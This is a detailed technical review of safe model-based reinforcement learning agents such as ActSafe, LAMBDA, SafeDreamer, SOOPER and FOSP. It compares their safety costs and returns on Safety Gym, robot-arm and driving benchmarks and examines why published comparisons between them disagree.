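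A large step could still jump over the barrier. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore choose each step size so that the margin shrinks by at most half. With a limit of 25 and a current cost of 21, the next step can reach at most 23, and the one after that 24. They prove that every step of training stays within the limit with high probability. The proof requires a safe start with some margin, a known bound on how sharply the constraint can curve, and known bounds on measurement error. They classify the augmented Lagrangian, which LAMBDA uses, as an "infeasible" method because it can break the constraint on its way to a solution.

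Measurement errors matter most near the limit. If the true margin is 0.5 and the estimate is off by up to 0.4, the penalty weight, which is one divided by the margin, could be anywhere from 1.1 to 10 instead of 2. The method therefore needs many measurements there. For general problems, the number of measurements needed for its guarantee grows as ε⁻⁷, where ε is the allowed error. The best possible rate without safety constraints is ε⁻⁴.

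That guarantee also covers only reaching a point where small changes no longer help, which may not be the best policy. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) gives stronger convergence guarantees for log-barrier training in CMDPs, along with safe exploration.

In ActSafe, the barrier acts on the cost that the world model predicts. It prevents the optimiser from exceeding the cost limit in imagined rollouts, but it can't correct a model that underestimates the real cost.

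### From the theorem to camera images

For image tasks, ActSafe replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of RSSMs. At each imagined step, it picks one member's prediction at random and measures how much all the members disagree. During exploration the disagreement serves as the reward, and throughout training it also raises the predicted cost:

$$\text{pessimistic cost}=c+\lambda_u\,\lVert\sigma\rVert$$

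The weight λ_u is a tuned hyperparameter. If a step has a predicted cost of 0.01 and the disagreement adds 0.02, the step counts as 0.03. Over 1,000 such steps, the disagreement raises the estimated total cost from 10 to 30, which puts the policy's estimate over a limit of 25.

Most of the theorem's conditions fail in this version:

| The theorem assumes | In Safety Gym with images |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz cost | Cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard |
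| Gaussian noise with fixed variance | The simulator runs a random number of steps between observations |
| Calibrated model | Nothing guarantees that the ensemble's disagreement covers its error |
| Known cost and full state | The agent has to learn about both from images |
| Safe starting policies | The agent has a warm-up period without safety penalties |

The loss of calibration is serious because disagreement can shrink over a long rollout while the prediction gets worse, as Berger and colleagues found. The log barrier's guarantee no longer holds either, because it requires unbiased estimates, and As and colleagues acknowledge that they can't formally satisfy this requirement.

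As and colleagues consider it impractical to keep an agent safe when its network starts with random weights and it has no prior knowledge. Their main visual tests therefore begin with 200,000 warm-up steps in which the agent collects data without being penalised for unsafe behaviour. Every method in the comparison gets the same warm-up. They compare the warm-up to a controlled or supervised period before deployment, and note that it makes up under 5% of the data.

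The warm-up still lasts 200 episodes. If an agent averaged 50 unsafe steps per episode, it would take 10,000 unsafe steps during the warm-up, as many as in 400 later episodes at the limit of 25 per episode. ActSafe's results on images therefore show how well it stays safe after an initial period of unprotected learning.

### What ActSafe's tests found

The tests with Gaussian processes are closest to the theory. A pendulum must not spin too fast, and a cart balancing a pole must stay near the middle of its track. ActSafe explored each environment for ten episodes and then used its model to plan how to swing the pendulum or pole upright. It incurred no cost during learning, but a version without pessimism did, as did OPAX, a similar exploration method without safety constraints. Because of its pessimism, ActSafe reached a lower reward than both.

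These tests show the value of pessimism, but they don't test the barrier, because As and colleagues used a large fixed penalty on excess cost instead. A log barrier could not have worked on the pendulum, because the cost limit there is zero and no policy can have a cost below that.

Another set of tests used camera images and rewards that were hard to find. For example, in the new version of the Button task, the robot earned reward only within 0.1 units of the button. ActSafe did substantially better on all three Safety Gym tasks than a version that pursued only the task reward. It exceeded the cost limit once, on the Goal task.

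On a cart-pole task with sparse rewards, neither a method that explored with random actions nor one that maximized only the task reward found a useful policy. A method that added model uncertainty to the task reward found a useful policy, but ActSafe's was better.

The safety constraint even seemed to help exploration on this task. After a million exploration steps, ActSafe could solve the task but OPAX could not. OPAX succeeded after 1.25 million, though it broke the safety constraint. As and colleagues attribute ActSafe's faster progress to the constraint confining it to a smaller region, so that it reached the rewarding states sooner.

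ActSafe tests its log barrier by replacing it with LAMBDA's augmented Lagrangian and keeping the same warm-up. The Lagrangian version failed to stay within the cost limit throughout training, while the barrier version stayed within it but had a slightly lower return. Since both versions had the same initial data, the result suggests that much of ActSafe's safety comes from its optimiser.

The last experiment replaced the warm-up with 300,000 steps in a "simulator", after which the robot's motor gearing or the floor's damping changed. Without the barrier and pessimism, ActSafe didn't always stay safe after the change. Pessimism sometimes reduced the reward. Both environments were versions of the same Safety Gym task, so the gap between them was probably much smaller than the gap between a simulator and a real robot.

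### A cautious policy to fall back on

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, a later paper by As and others, criticises ActSafe's separate exploration phase. The agent must first train a policy unrelated to its task, and the theorem allows arbitrarily poor returns until that phase ends. The paper's method, SOOPER, explores while pursuing the reward and relies on a cautious policy from a simulator or recorded data.

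Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost if the cautious policy took over after this action. Suppose the limit is 25 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 15. If the estimate is 8, the total is 23 and the robot takes the action. If the estimate is 12, the total is 27 and the cautious policy acts instead. (The actual calculation discounts later costs.)

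During training, an imagined rollout ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of that policy's return, so it learns to avoid takeovers when it can do better on its own. The reward-seeking policy in unmodified AMBS did not get this signal.

SOOPER stayed within its cost limits throughout training on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the cautious policy. In another test, the cautious policy was trained on 2 million recorded steps of PointGoal1. SOOPER improved on that policy and outperformed all the baselines while staying within the limit. SOOPER uses an ensemble of simpler networks rather than RSSMs, so these results don't show how well the approach would work in a Dreamer agent.

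### FOSP: recorded data first, then fine-tuning

*FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2025) also starts with recorded data, but it uses a Dreamer-style method that builds on SafeDreamer. It trains in two stages.

In the offline stage, the agent learns a world model and a policy only from recordings. A critic trained this way may overestimate the value of actions that the recordings don't contain. To reduce this risk, FOSP trains a separate value network that depends only on the state, and also trains the critic on recorded rewards.

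A further network estimates u, the probability that the policy will break a constraint at some point after the current state. The policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on the better ones:

$$w=(1-u)\,e^{\beta_1A^r}+u\,e^{-\beta_2A^c}$$

A^r is how much more return than usual an action is expected to bring, and A^c is how much more cost. With both β values set to 10, an action with A^r = 0.1 and A^c = 0.1 has a weight of 2.7 in a safe state (u = 0), so the policy imitates it strongly. The weight falls to 0.37 where a violation seems certain (u = 1). An augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty on cost.

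In the online stage, FOSP freezes the offline policy and trains a new one alongside it. Each policy proposes an action, and FOSP picks one at random, favouring the one with the better balance of estimated return and cost. This preference is very weak with the published settings, because the formula divides the difference in scores, which is normally at most 2, by a temperature of 10. The higher-scoring action therefore has at most about a 55% chance of being picked. If the formula was meant to multiply by 10, the preference would be much stronger.

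Cao and colleagues tested FOSP on Safety-Gymnasium with camera images, using a million offline training steps and 500,000 online steps. They gave SafeDreamer's BSRP-Lag variant the same recordings and fine-tuning:

| Task | FOSP return, before → after fine-tuning | FOSP cost, before → after | SafeDreamer return, after | SafeDreamer cost, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 18.7 → 21.5 | 1.4 → 0.2 | 19.2 | 0.02 |
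| PointButton1 | 14.7 → 18.1 | 9.5 → 2.1 | 10.7 | 4.5 |
| PointPush1 | 4.0 → 13.2 | 18.1 → 0.1 | 10.3 | 0.12 |
| PointGoal2 | 8.1 → 13.5 | 7.5 → 0.23 | 12.7 | 0.3 |
| CarGoal2 | 10.1 → 14.5 | 1.6 → 0.07 | 9.8 | 0.09 |

FOSP had the higher return on every task, but the difference in cost was tiny except on PointButton1. Fine-tuning did not lower costs steadily. On PointGoal1, the cost rose from 1.5 to 3.4 in the first 20,000 online steps before falling to 0.3 by step 100,000. On PointPush1, the offline policy had a cost of 18.1, which fine-tuning reduced to 1.2 within 20,000 steps.

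### Why the recordings need accidents

FOSP's recordings contain a lot of unsafe behaviour. For each task, Cao and colleagues collected 200 episodes from a random policy, 200 from SafeDreamer and 200 from DreamerV3, which ignores cost. SafeDreamer and DreamerV3 had each been trained for 1.5 million steps, and that training involved collisions.

When Cao and colleagues used only safe episodes, the resulting policy earned high returns but often broke the constraints. The world model had learned to always predict zero cost, so the policy did not learn to avoid hazards. With only unsafe episodes, the policy became too cautious to do the task well. Adding random episodes helped in both cases.

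Model exploitation is another problem in the offline stage, because no new experience corrects the model. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) raises the same concern about planning from recorded data alone. Its planner refines a plan found by random sampling and applies a learned safety condition to every step. The planner was much less safe without that starting plan. FOSP relies on its online stage to correct the model, so some of the model's mistakes can affect the real robot.

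This happened in Cao and colleagues' test with a Franka robot arm, which had to touch a target without hitting obstacles. They recorded 200 movements by remote control, 50 of which included a collision. They then changed the shape of the obstacles or the target, or added obstacles, and fine-tuned the policy for 40 steps. Over three tasks with 20 tests each, the combined results were:

| Stage | Reached the target | Hit an obstacle |
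|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 18 of 60 | 32 of 60 |
| During fine-tuning | 24 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| After fine-tuning | 35 of 60 | 14 of 60 |

Fine-tuning helped, but the arm hit an obstacle in about 40% of the tests during fine-tuning. An appendix describes FOSP as learning with zero constraint violations, which these figures contradict. FOSP also failed in a simulated test where the task stayed the same but the hazards and goals looked completely different.

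### What replaces dangerous trial and error

All these methods need some knowledge of danger before the agent can act safely, but they get it from different places:

| Method | Source of knowledge | Where accidents may happen |
|---|---|---|
| ActSafe's theorem | Safe starting policies and a calibrated model | During exploration, within the cost limit |
| ActSafe on images | 200,000 steps without safety penalties | During the warm-up |
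| ActSafe with changed dynamics | 300,000 steps in a similar environment | In the simulator |
| SOOPER | A cautious policy and a calibrated model | In the simulator or recordings behind that policy |
| FOSP | Recordings that include unsafe behaviour | While someone makes the recordings, and during fine-tuning |

A simulator is the most attractive source of training data for a robot that could hurt someone, because simulated collisions are harmless, but it is hard to know how far the simulator differs from reality. ActSafe needs enough pessimism to cover the difference, and SOOPER's theorem assumes that the cautious policy stays safe under every plausible version of the dynamics. Recordings make sense when they include accidents that have already happened, as with vehicle crashes. A company whose machines have always operated safely would have the kind of data that led to unsafe behavior in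 FOSP.

A warm-up is reasonable if collisions can be kept from doing much damage, for instance with foam obstacles and low speeds. But the cost head would then learn what foam obstacles look like and might not recognise the real ones.

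## How the methods compare on safety and return

Researchers have seldom tested these methods under the same conditions, and the two groups that compared LAMBDA with SafeDreamer reached opposite results. Huang and colleagues found that SafeDreamer had a 94.3% lower safety cost than LAMBDA at a similar return. The ActSafe paper (As et al.), which shares two authors with the LAMBDA paper, found SafeDreamer's BSRP-Lag variant generally worse than LAMBDA on both safety and return.

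### LAMBDA and methods without a world model

As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six Safety Gym tasks, using camera images and a cost limit of 25. They trained five agents per task, for 1 million steps on the first three tasks below and 2 million on the others, and averaged each agent's results over ten test episodes:

| Task | Return | Cost return | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 18.8 | 11.2 | 0.034 |
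| PointGoal2 | 13.3 | 9.1 | 0.043 |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7 | 23.1 | 0.036 |
| PointPush1 | 0.3 | 21.4 | 0.017 |
| PointButton1 | 5.4 | 21.7 | 0.038 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 5.9 | 11.4 | 0.046 |

LAMBDA met the limit on all six tasks, but on three of them its average cost was less than 4 below the limit. If the costs of single episodes had a standard deviation of 30, an average over 50 episodes would have a standard error of about 4, so LAMBDA could exceed the limit on one of those tasks in a repeat. During training, the cost rate stayed below 0.025 only on PointPush1, which LAMBDA failed to learn.

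The baselines were CPO and two methods that add an adjustable penalty on cost to standard algorithms, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian. They trained for 10 million steps, or 100 million with the Doggo robot, so LAMBDA had between a fifth and a fiftieth of their data. They also had pseudo-lidar instead of a camera. The next table divides each return by that of standard PPO and marks the agents that exceeded the cost limit:

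| Task | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | LAMBDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 0.51 (over) | 0.24 | 0.90 (over) | 1.08 |
| PointGoal2 | 0.12 (over) | 0.09 (over) | 0.31 (over) | 0.90 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 1.58 (over) | 1.28 |
| PointPush1 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 1.61 (over) | 0.20 |
| PointButton1 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.52 (over) | 0.29 |
| DoggoGoal1 | −1.26 (over) | −0.89 (over) | −0.72 (over) | 5.40 |
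| Average | 0.11 | −0.01 | 0.70 | 1.53 |
| Average without DoggoGoal1 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.75 |

LAMBDA's average normalized return is more than twice CPO's, but only because of DoggoGoal1. Without that task, CPO's average is higher. Each return is divided by standard PPO's, which was only about 1.1 on DoggoGoal1, so LAMBDA's return of 5.9 becomes a very high score. LAMBDA's result on this task is still impressive, because it learned to walk to goals while all three baselines ended with negative returns after 100 million steps.

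Ray and colleagues rank any agent that exceeds the limit below any agent that stays within it. By that rule, LAMBDA ranks above CPO on all six tasks, because CPO exceeded the limit on every one. TRPO-Lagrangian arguably did better than LAMBDA on PointPush1, where it stayed within the limit and earned about 3.5 times LAMBDA's return.

LAMBDA had a higher average cost rate per training step than the Lagrangian methods, at 47% of standard PPO's rate, against 40% for TRPO-Lagrangian and 41% for PPO-Lagrangian. But LAMBDA needed far fewer steps. On PointGoal1, its total was about 34,000 units of cost, while TRPO-Lagrangian's lower rate of about 0.029 comes to 285,000 over 10 million steps. On DoggoGoal1, the totals are about 92,000 for LAMBDA and 3.7 million for TRPO-Lagrangian. For a robot that has to learn in the real world, the total number of accidents matters more than the rate, so its lower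 total is probably LAMBDA's most important advantage.

The saving is in data rather than computation. Training for 1 million steps took about 18 hours on one graphics card, but the Point robot would need about 30 minutes of real time to collect the data, according to an estimate by As and colleagues.

LAMBDA's returns on most tasks were similar to those of the version that ignored cost, so meeting the cost limit of 25 reduced them little. The result on PointGoal2 is less clear, because the LAMBDA paper's main text describes the returns there as similar, but an appendix lists PointGoal2 and DoggoGoal1 as the exceptions.

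### SafeDreamer at a limit of 2

Huang and colleagues compared SafeDreamer with LAMBDA on five image tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, the same tasks as above without DoggoGoal1. They trained each method for 2 million steps, with five runs per task and ten test episodes per run. BSRP-Lag earned about the same reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less cost. On PointGoal1 and PointPush1, SafeDreamer matched DreamerV3's return.

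It isn't clear whether the 94.3% is a reduction in total cost or only in the cost above the limit. Huang and colleagues normalise their scores using Ray and colleagues' method, which counts only the cost above the limit. If LAMBDA's cost were 20 and SafeDreamer's were 3, SafeDreamer's total cost would be 85% lower, but its excess over a limit of 2 would be 94.4% lower (1 instead of 18). The paper presents the five tasks as charts without a table of scores, so readers can't easily check which calculation produced the figure.

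The choice of limit matters more. Under Huang and colleagues' own ranking rules, an agent that meets the limit beats one that does not. If both meet it, the one with the higher return wins, and if their returns are similar, the one whose cost converges faster wins. All of LAMBDA's costs in its original tests were below 25, so at that limit the two methods would have been close to a tie, separated only by how fast their costs converged. LAMBDA does not meet a limit of 2. This stricter limit is closer to what a real robot needs, but LAMBDA's designers did not tune it for that limit.

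### LAMBDA's settings in that comparison

Huang and colleagues ran LAMBDA's official code and report changing two settings. They lowered the cost limit from 25 to 2 and made the agent repeat each action for four simulator steps instead of two. They chose the longer repeat because they found it helped both LAMBDA and SafeDreamer, so LAMBDA did benefit from some tuning.

All the other listed values match the originals, including those that control how strongly LAMBDA enforces its limit. For new safety tasks, As and colleagues recommend first trying different orders of magnitude for the initial Lagrange multiplier, the penalty coefficient and the rate at which that coefficient grows, and then adjusting the cost discount. Huang and colleagues list no change to any of these four settings.

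A rough calculation suggests that a method with LAMBDA's penalty settings could easily settle well above the new cost limit of 2. The penalty coefficient starts at 5 × 10⁻⁹ and presumably grows by 0.001% per update. LAMBDA makes about 200,000 updates over 2 million steps. If its estimated cost stays at 10, which is 8 above the limit, those updates raise the multiplier to only about 0.026. The agent would then give up a unit of return only if doing so lowered the estimated cost by at least 39. The real multiplier may have been higher, because the published equations don't fully account for how strict LAMBDA was in its original tests.

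Results for PPO-Lagrangian also suggest that lowering the cost limit is not enough to reduce cost. Latyshev and colleagues ran it on seven tasks with limits of 25 and 2. With the stricter limit, its cost fell on four tasks but rose on the other three, for example from 24.2 to 33.5 on PointPush1. Its cost fell below 2 on only two tasks, with returns of 0 and 0.2. The results varied a lot between runs. PPO-Lagrangian has no world model, but it uses the same kind of adjustable penalty on cost.

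BSRP-Lag, by contrast, got an adjustment that brought it closer to zero cost. It compares the limit with the sum of 15 cost estimates instead of their average. The experiment is good evidence that SafeDreamer can reach nearly zero cost from images, but much weaker evidence that LAMBDA can't. It also doesn't show that better predictions account for the difference.

Huang and colleagues also tested two tasks, PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, in which the agents observe a list of numbers. They compared SafeDreamer with five methods without a world model and with MBPPO-Lag, which trains a PPO policy on data from an ensemble of learned models. To make the comparison fairer, they gave the model-free methods larger networks than usual. SafeDreamer had the best results, but it calculated cost from a known rule and had a cost limit of zero, while the baselines had a limit of 2. Knowing the rule could explain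 a good part of its lead.

### Safe SLAC: a latent model without imagination

Safe SLAC (Hogewind et al., 2022) helps separate the benefit of a world model's latent representation from the benefit of training on imagined rollouts. It adds a Lagrange multiplier to an earlier agent, SLAC (stochastic latent actor-critic). Like a Dreamer agent, it learns to compress images into a latent state and to predict how that state changes, but it does not generate imagined rollouts. Its policy and critics learn from latent states that the encoder infers from recorded experience, so the model only provides a representation that is easier to learn from than raw images.

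According to Huang and colleagues, Safe SLAC performs about as well as LAMBDA on image tasks. If so, LAMBDA's success on these tasks may come more from its latent state than from training in imagination. Imagination should still help an agent learn from less data, but the similar final scores aren't evidence that it leads to a better policy.

Safe SLAC did less well in the SafeDreamer comparison, where its cost fell and then levelled off. Huang and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in its world model. That explanation is surprising because Safe SLAC never trains on the model's predictions, although an inaccurate model could still produce a poor latent state. The multiplier may also have risen too slowly, which would leave the cost stuck above the limit. Huang and colleagues kept its starting value at 0.02 and its learning rate at 0.0002, even though they lowered the limit from 25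 to 2 and the action repeat rose from two to four, as with LAMBDA. They also lengthened the training sequences from 10 steps to 15.

### ActSafe's comparison reverses the order

In the ActSafe paper, As and colleagues compared their method with LAMBDA, BSRP-Lag and CPO on three Safety Gym tasks with the Point robot: reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box. They used the standard cost limit of 25 and trained for 5 million steps, starting with a 200,000-step warm-up without safety penalties. They did ten training runs with different random seeds and estimated each policy's return and cost from 50 episodes. The LAMBDA and SafeDreamer papers used half as many runs and a fifth as many test episodes per run.

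ActSafe violated the constraint much less than the other methods on all three tasks. Its return was slightly below LAMBDA's, which As and colleagues attribute to the caution needed to stay safe while learning. BSRP-Lag was generally less safe than both and had a lower return. The paper gives these results as learning curves, so the differences are hard to quantify.

In further tests with the four-legged Doggo robot, ActSafe again stayed safe, with a moderately lower return than LAMBDA. It was safer than CPO and had a higher return. It also had a higher return than BSRP-Lag, but As and colleagues do not say that ActSafe was safer. They left out the pushing task because none of the baselines could learn it with this robot.

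ActSafe's log barrier probably explains much of its lower cost. BSRP-Lag's poor showing is harder to explain.

### Why the two comparisons might disagree

The most obvious difference between BSRP-Lag and LAMBDA is the cost limit. Because BSRP-Lag adds up its cost estimates, a nominal limit of 25 starts to constrain it at about 1.25 unsafe steps per episode, compared with about 62.5 for LAMBDA. BSRP-Lag should therefore have been more cautious, which could explain its lower return but not its higher cost.

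The camera set-up also differed. Huang and colleagues gave their agents front and rear views, whereas As and colleagues used LAMBDA's original set-up, which has only a front view. The missing rear view may have raised BSRP-Lag's cost above its level in Huang and colleagues' tests. But LAMBDA and ActSafe had the same restricted view, so the camera explains the ranking only if BSRP-Lag depends on the rear view more than they do.

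The warm-up doesn't explain the ranking of BSRP-Lag and LAMBDA either, since all the methods got the same 200,000 steps. A Lagrange multiplier needs time to build up after a period without penalties, which gives ActSafe's barrier an advantage, but LAMBDA has the same disadvantage as BSRP-Lag.

Another difference is that Huang and colleagues' main claim concerns the final policy, while As and colleagues were interested in safety throughout learning. BSRP-Lag could exceed the limit early in training and still reach nearly zero cost by the end. That would reconcile their findings on safety, but not on return.

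The paper by As and colleagues also doesn't make clear which world model they used for BSRP-Lag. Their own implementation, they say, uses the older RSSM, while SafeDreamer uses the one from DreamerV3. If they ran BSRP-Lag with its own newer model, the result counts against Huang and colleagues' theory that an outdated base holds LAMBDA back. If they rebuilt it on the older model, they removed one of its advantages. They also fixed the ratio of training updates to environment steps to make the comparison fair, but a ratio that suits one method may not suit another.

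Tuning is the most plausible explanation because it could account for the results in both papers. Each group knew its own method well and ran the other's with a new limit, simulator and camera set-up. BSRP-Lag is especially easy to tune badly because its published penalty settings contradict each other. Neither paper settles which method is better. A convincing test would run LAMBDA and BSRP-Lag in one simulator with the same cameras, at limits of both 2 and 25, with equal effort spent tuning each.

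### A rerun with numerical input

Latyshev and colleagues reran SafeDreamer in 2025 as a baseline for their own method, SPOWL. They had no part in developing LAMBDA or SafeDreamer, but they did have an interest in SPOWL doing well. They trained on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks for 5 million steps, with lidar and measurements of the robot's own body as input instead of images. TD-MPC2, the agent on which SPOWL builds, shows what is possible when an agent ignores cost. Each entry gives the return and then the cost return:

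| Task | SafeDreamer | SPOWL | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 27.5 / 52.3 |
| PointGoal2 | 5.2 / 0 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 27.4 / 179.0 |
| PointPush1 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 18.7 / 1.8 | 20.8 / 34.2 |
| PointButton1 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 10.0 / 5.4 | 33.4 / 103.3 |
| CarGoal1 | 6.6 / 0 | 31.3 / 1.0 | 34.8 / 51.2 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 1.1 / 0 | 19.0 / 0.3 | 27.9 / 72.6 |
| AntGoal1 | 0.2 / 0 | 38.9 / 2.0 | 61.0 / 70.9 |

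SafeDreamer was very safe on five tasks but had low return, and on three of them it did almost nothing useful. On PointGoal1 and PointPush1, where its return was higher, the reported spread in its cost was about as large as the average. During training, it had a lower cost rate than SPOWL on five of the seven tasks. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that SPOWL may violate constraints early in training, before it finds a good policy.

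The ranking of SPOWL and SafeDreamer depends on the safety limit. At a limit of 25, both methods stay within it on every task, and SPOWL has the higher return on each. At a limit of 2, SPOWL exceeds it on PointGoal2 and PointButton1, so SafeDreamer ranks higher on both, even though its return on PointButton1 is only 0.1.

The low returns don't necessarily contradict Huang and colleagues' results. For tasks with numerical input, Huang and colleagues made the observations easier for the model to learn and calculated cost from a known rule. Latyshev and colleagues don't say whether they did either. They also don't state SafeDreamer's cost limit, which of its variants they ran or how many runs they averaged. On AntGoal1, they report that SafeDreamer could not begin collecting data properly, because it needs episodes of more than 16 steps and that task can end sooner. This software limitation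 isn't evidence about SafeDreamer's approach to safety.

The paper also says that model-free methods learned DoggoGoal1 and AntGoal1 while SafeDreamer stagnated. But in its table, every model-free method has a return of zero on DoggoGoal1, while SafeDreamer has a return of 1.1, which is also low.

With images as input, BSRP-Lag did much better when another group, Cao and colleagues, ran it in their FOSP tests. It combined a good return with almost no cost on most tasks. It had an easier start than if it had learned from scratch, because its training recordings included episodes from a SafeDreamer agent.

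*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper by the same three authors as the SPOWL paper, still describes SafeDreamer as the state of the art on short Safety Gym tasks, even after the 2025 rerun.

### Comparisons inside one world model

Some of the most useful evidence in the SPOWL paper comes from experiments that change only one part of the agent. Latyshev and colleagues replaced SPOWL's planning rule with the constrained cross-entropy method, which SafeDreamer uses. They kept the same world model and tried two ways of estimating a plan's cost.

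With only the predicted costs of the next three steps, the planner learned the task quickly but needed an extremely small limit to stay safe, which greatly reduced its return. When the planner also used the cost critic's long-term estimate, a low limit stopped the agent from exploring. Early in training, the policy is unsafe and the critic predicts high costs for everything, so no plan meets the limit until those estimates fall. Higher limits let the agent learn but led to a steep rise in violations. SPOWL's relative rule avoided both problems. SafeDreamer looks 15 decisions ahead rather than three, so the problem with using only short-term costs should be less severe there, but the experiment supports its decision to keep the critic out of the safety test.

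Another experiment is relevant to LAMBDA's pessimism. SPOWL has five cost critics, and Latyshev and colleagues compared ways of combining their estimates. When they trained the critics towards the highest estimate, the critics overestimated cost and the agent performed worse. Training towards the lowest estimate led to dangerous violations, and the average worked best. When they instead used the highest estimate only to update the policy, the agent was generally safer, but on PointGoal2 and PointPush1 its return fell without a corresponding gain in safety. LAMBDA uses the highest cost estimate both to train its critic and to update its policy. Its estimates come from five sampled models rather than five critics, so the result may not apply, but it suggests that an average might be a better target for LAMBDA's cost critic.

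The SPOWL tests complicate Huang and colleagues' suggestion that a trained policy suits the pushing task better than planning does. In SPOWL, planning reduced the cost rate on PointPush1, which Latyshev and colleagues attribute to its ability to predict where a badly placed box would cause trouble. An agent that switched between planning and its policy earned much more reward on this task than agents that used only one. SPOWL's planner starts from action sequences generated by the policy, while SafeDreamer's planner does not in the image tasks, which may be why it did worse.

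### Nightmare Dreamer on the Circle task

Oseni and colleagues tested Nightmare Dreamer with the Point and Car robots on Circle1, the easiest of three tasks in which a robot earns reward for moving in a circle and incurs a cost for every step outside a boundary. Nightmare Dreamer, which used camera images, learned faster than the model-free baselines from the Safe Policy Optimization benchmark and kept its cost close to zero, well below the limit.

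The Nightmare Dreamer paper reports a nearly 20-fold improvement in efficiency over the baselines, but its charts show 1 million steps for Nightmare Dreamer and 10 million for the baselines, a factor of ten. The higher figure could be right if Nightmare Dreamer matched the baselines' final results after about 500,000 steps, but the paper doesn't report how many steps that took. It also has no table of scores and doesn't state the number of training runs.

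The results are weak evidence of how Nightmare Dreamer compares with LAMBDA, SafeDreamer or ActSafe, because none of them was a baseline and Circle1 is very different from a task with scattered obstacles and moving goals. The closing claim of "zero constraint violations" is also too strong, since the reported cost is only nearly zero. Oseni and colleagues list comparisons with other model-based methods as future work.

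### Which rankings hold

The main comparisons differ in almost every condition that could affect the result:

| Comparison | Cost limit | Input | Training steps | Runs per task | Main baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As and colleagues (LAMBDA) | 25 | Front camera for LAMBDA, pseudo-lidar for baselines | 1–2 million for LAMBDA, 10–100 million for baselines | 5 | CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian |
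| Huang and colleagues (SafeDreamer), image tasks | 2 | Front and rear cameras | 2 million | 5 | LAMBDA, Safe SLAC, DreamerV3 |
| As and colleagues (ActSafe) | 25 | Front camera | 5 million, including warm-up | 10 | LAMBDA, BSRP-Lag, CPO |
| Latyshev and colleagues (SPOWL) | 2 or 25 for baselines, not stated for SafeDreamer | Lidar and body measurements | 5 million | Not stated | SafeDreamer, TD-MPC2, three model-free methods |
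| Oseni and colleagues (Nightmare Dreamer) | Not stated | Camera | 1 million, 10 million for baselines | Not stated | Model-free methods |

LAMBDA's advantage over model-free methods is fairly well supported when data are scarce. It met the cost limit on all six of its original tasks, which no baseline did, and it used far fewer steps. Not every Dreamer agent has this advantage. In the rerun by Latyshev and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian with a cost limit of 25 had a return of 14.5 and a cost of 19.7 on PointGoal1, so by the standard rule it beat SafeDreamer, which had a return of 12.0.

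The finding that ActSafe incurs lower cost than LAMBDA during training, after the warm-up, is also credible. This comparison has the most runs, and the group that ran it knows LAMBDA well enough to have run it properly. Replacing ActSafe's barrier with LAMBDA's update rule made ActSafe less safe, which suggests that the barrier helps lower the cost. LAMBDA still achieves a slightly higher return. As far as these papers show, no other group has confirmed either result.

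SafeDreamer has the best evidence for reaching nearly zero final cost from images, and Cao and colleagues' tests support this. It is still unclear how its return compares with LAMBDA's and whether it is safe at a cost limit of 25. SPOWL's large lead over SafeDreamer applies only to numerical input and comes from a rerun with several unstated settings. ActSafe is the better starting point if accidents during training are the main concern and a supervised warm-up is possible. SafeDreamer is better if only the final policy has to be safe.

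## Tests in driving and robotics

Huang and colleagues also tested SafeDreamer on three simulated driving tasks, which are less like Safety Gym's small, cluttered floors. They used BSRP-Lag, the variant that acts without searching.

### SafeDreamer behind the wheel

In the traffic simulator MetaDrive, a car has to reach a destination, and every step in which it hits something or leaves the road adds 1 to its safety cost. Huang and colleagues report that after 4 million training steps, SafeDreamer's car arrived in all 10 evaluation runs with an average cost of 2.2. PPO with a reward shaped to include safety arrived 72% of the time with a cost of 14.1. When traffic ahead was dense, SafeDreamer's car stopped and waited for it to thin out.

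The car was trained and tested on the same road. The other vehicles started in new positions each time, but the result doesn't show that the car could handle an unfamiliar road. Ten runs is also a small sample, since a car that arrives 74% of the time would have about a 5% chance of arriving ten times in a row. The comparison leaves out DreamerV3, so it can't show how much the cost limit reduced performance.

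The tests on the other two tasks, Car-Racing and FormulaOne, do include DreamerV3. Car-Racing is a two-dimensional game seen from above, with a new track in every episode, and its cost is the number of steps in which a wheel skids. In FormulaOne, the agent has a first-person camera, starts at one of seven checkpoints on a racetrack and has to avoid barriers and fences.

| Task | Return, SafeDreamer | Return, DreamerV3 | Return lost | Cost, SafeDreamer | Cost, DreamerV3 |
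|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing | 763.1 | 775.1 | 1.5% | 0.04 | 580.1 |
| FormulaOne | 25.3 | 32.2 | 21% | 0.43 | 56.4 |

The safety constraint barely reduced performance in Car-Racing but reduced it considerably in FormulaOne. A plausible reason is that a skidding car loses grip, so driving without skids is nearly as fast, while the fastest line around a racetrack passes close to the fences. Skidding also depends mostly on how hard the agent steers, brakes and accelerates, so Car-Racing hardly tests whether the cost head can recognise an obstacle. FormulaOne does test that, and near-zero cost from a 64-by-64 image is a good result. No other constrained method was tested on either task, so the results don't show whether LAMBDA or PPO-Lagrangian would have done as well.

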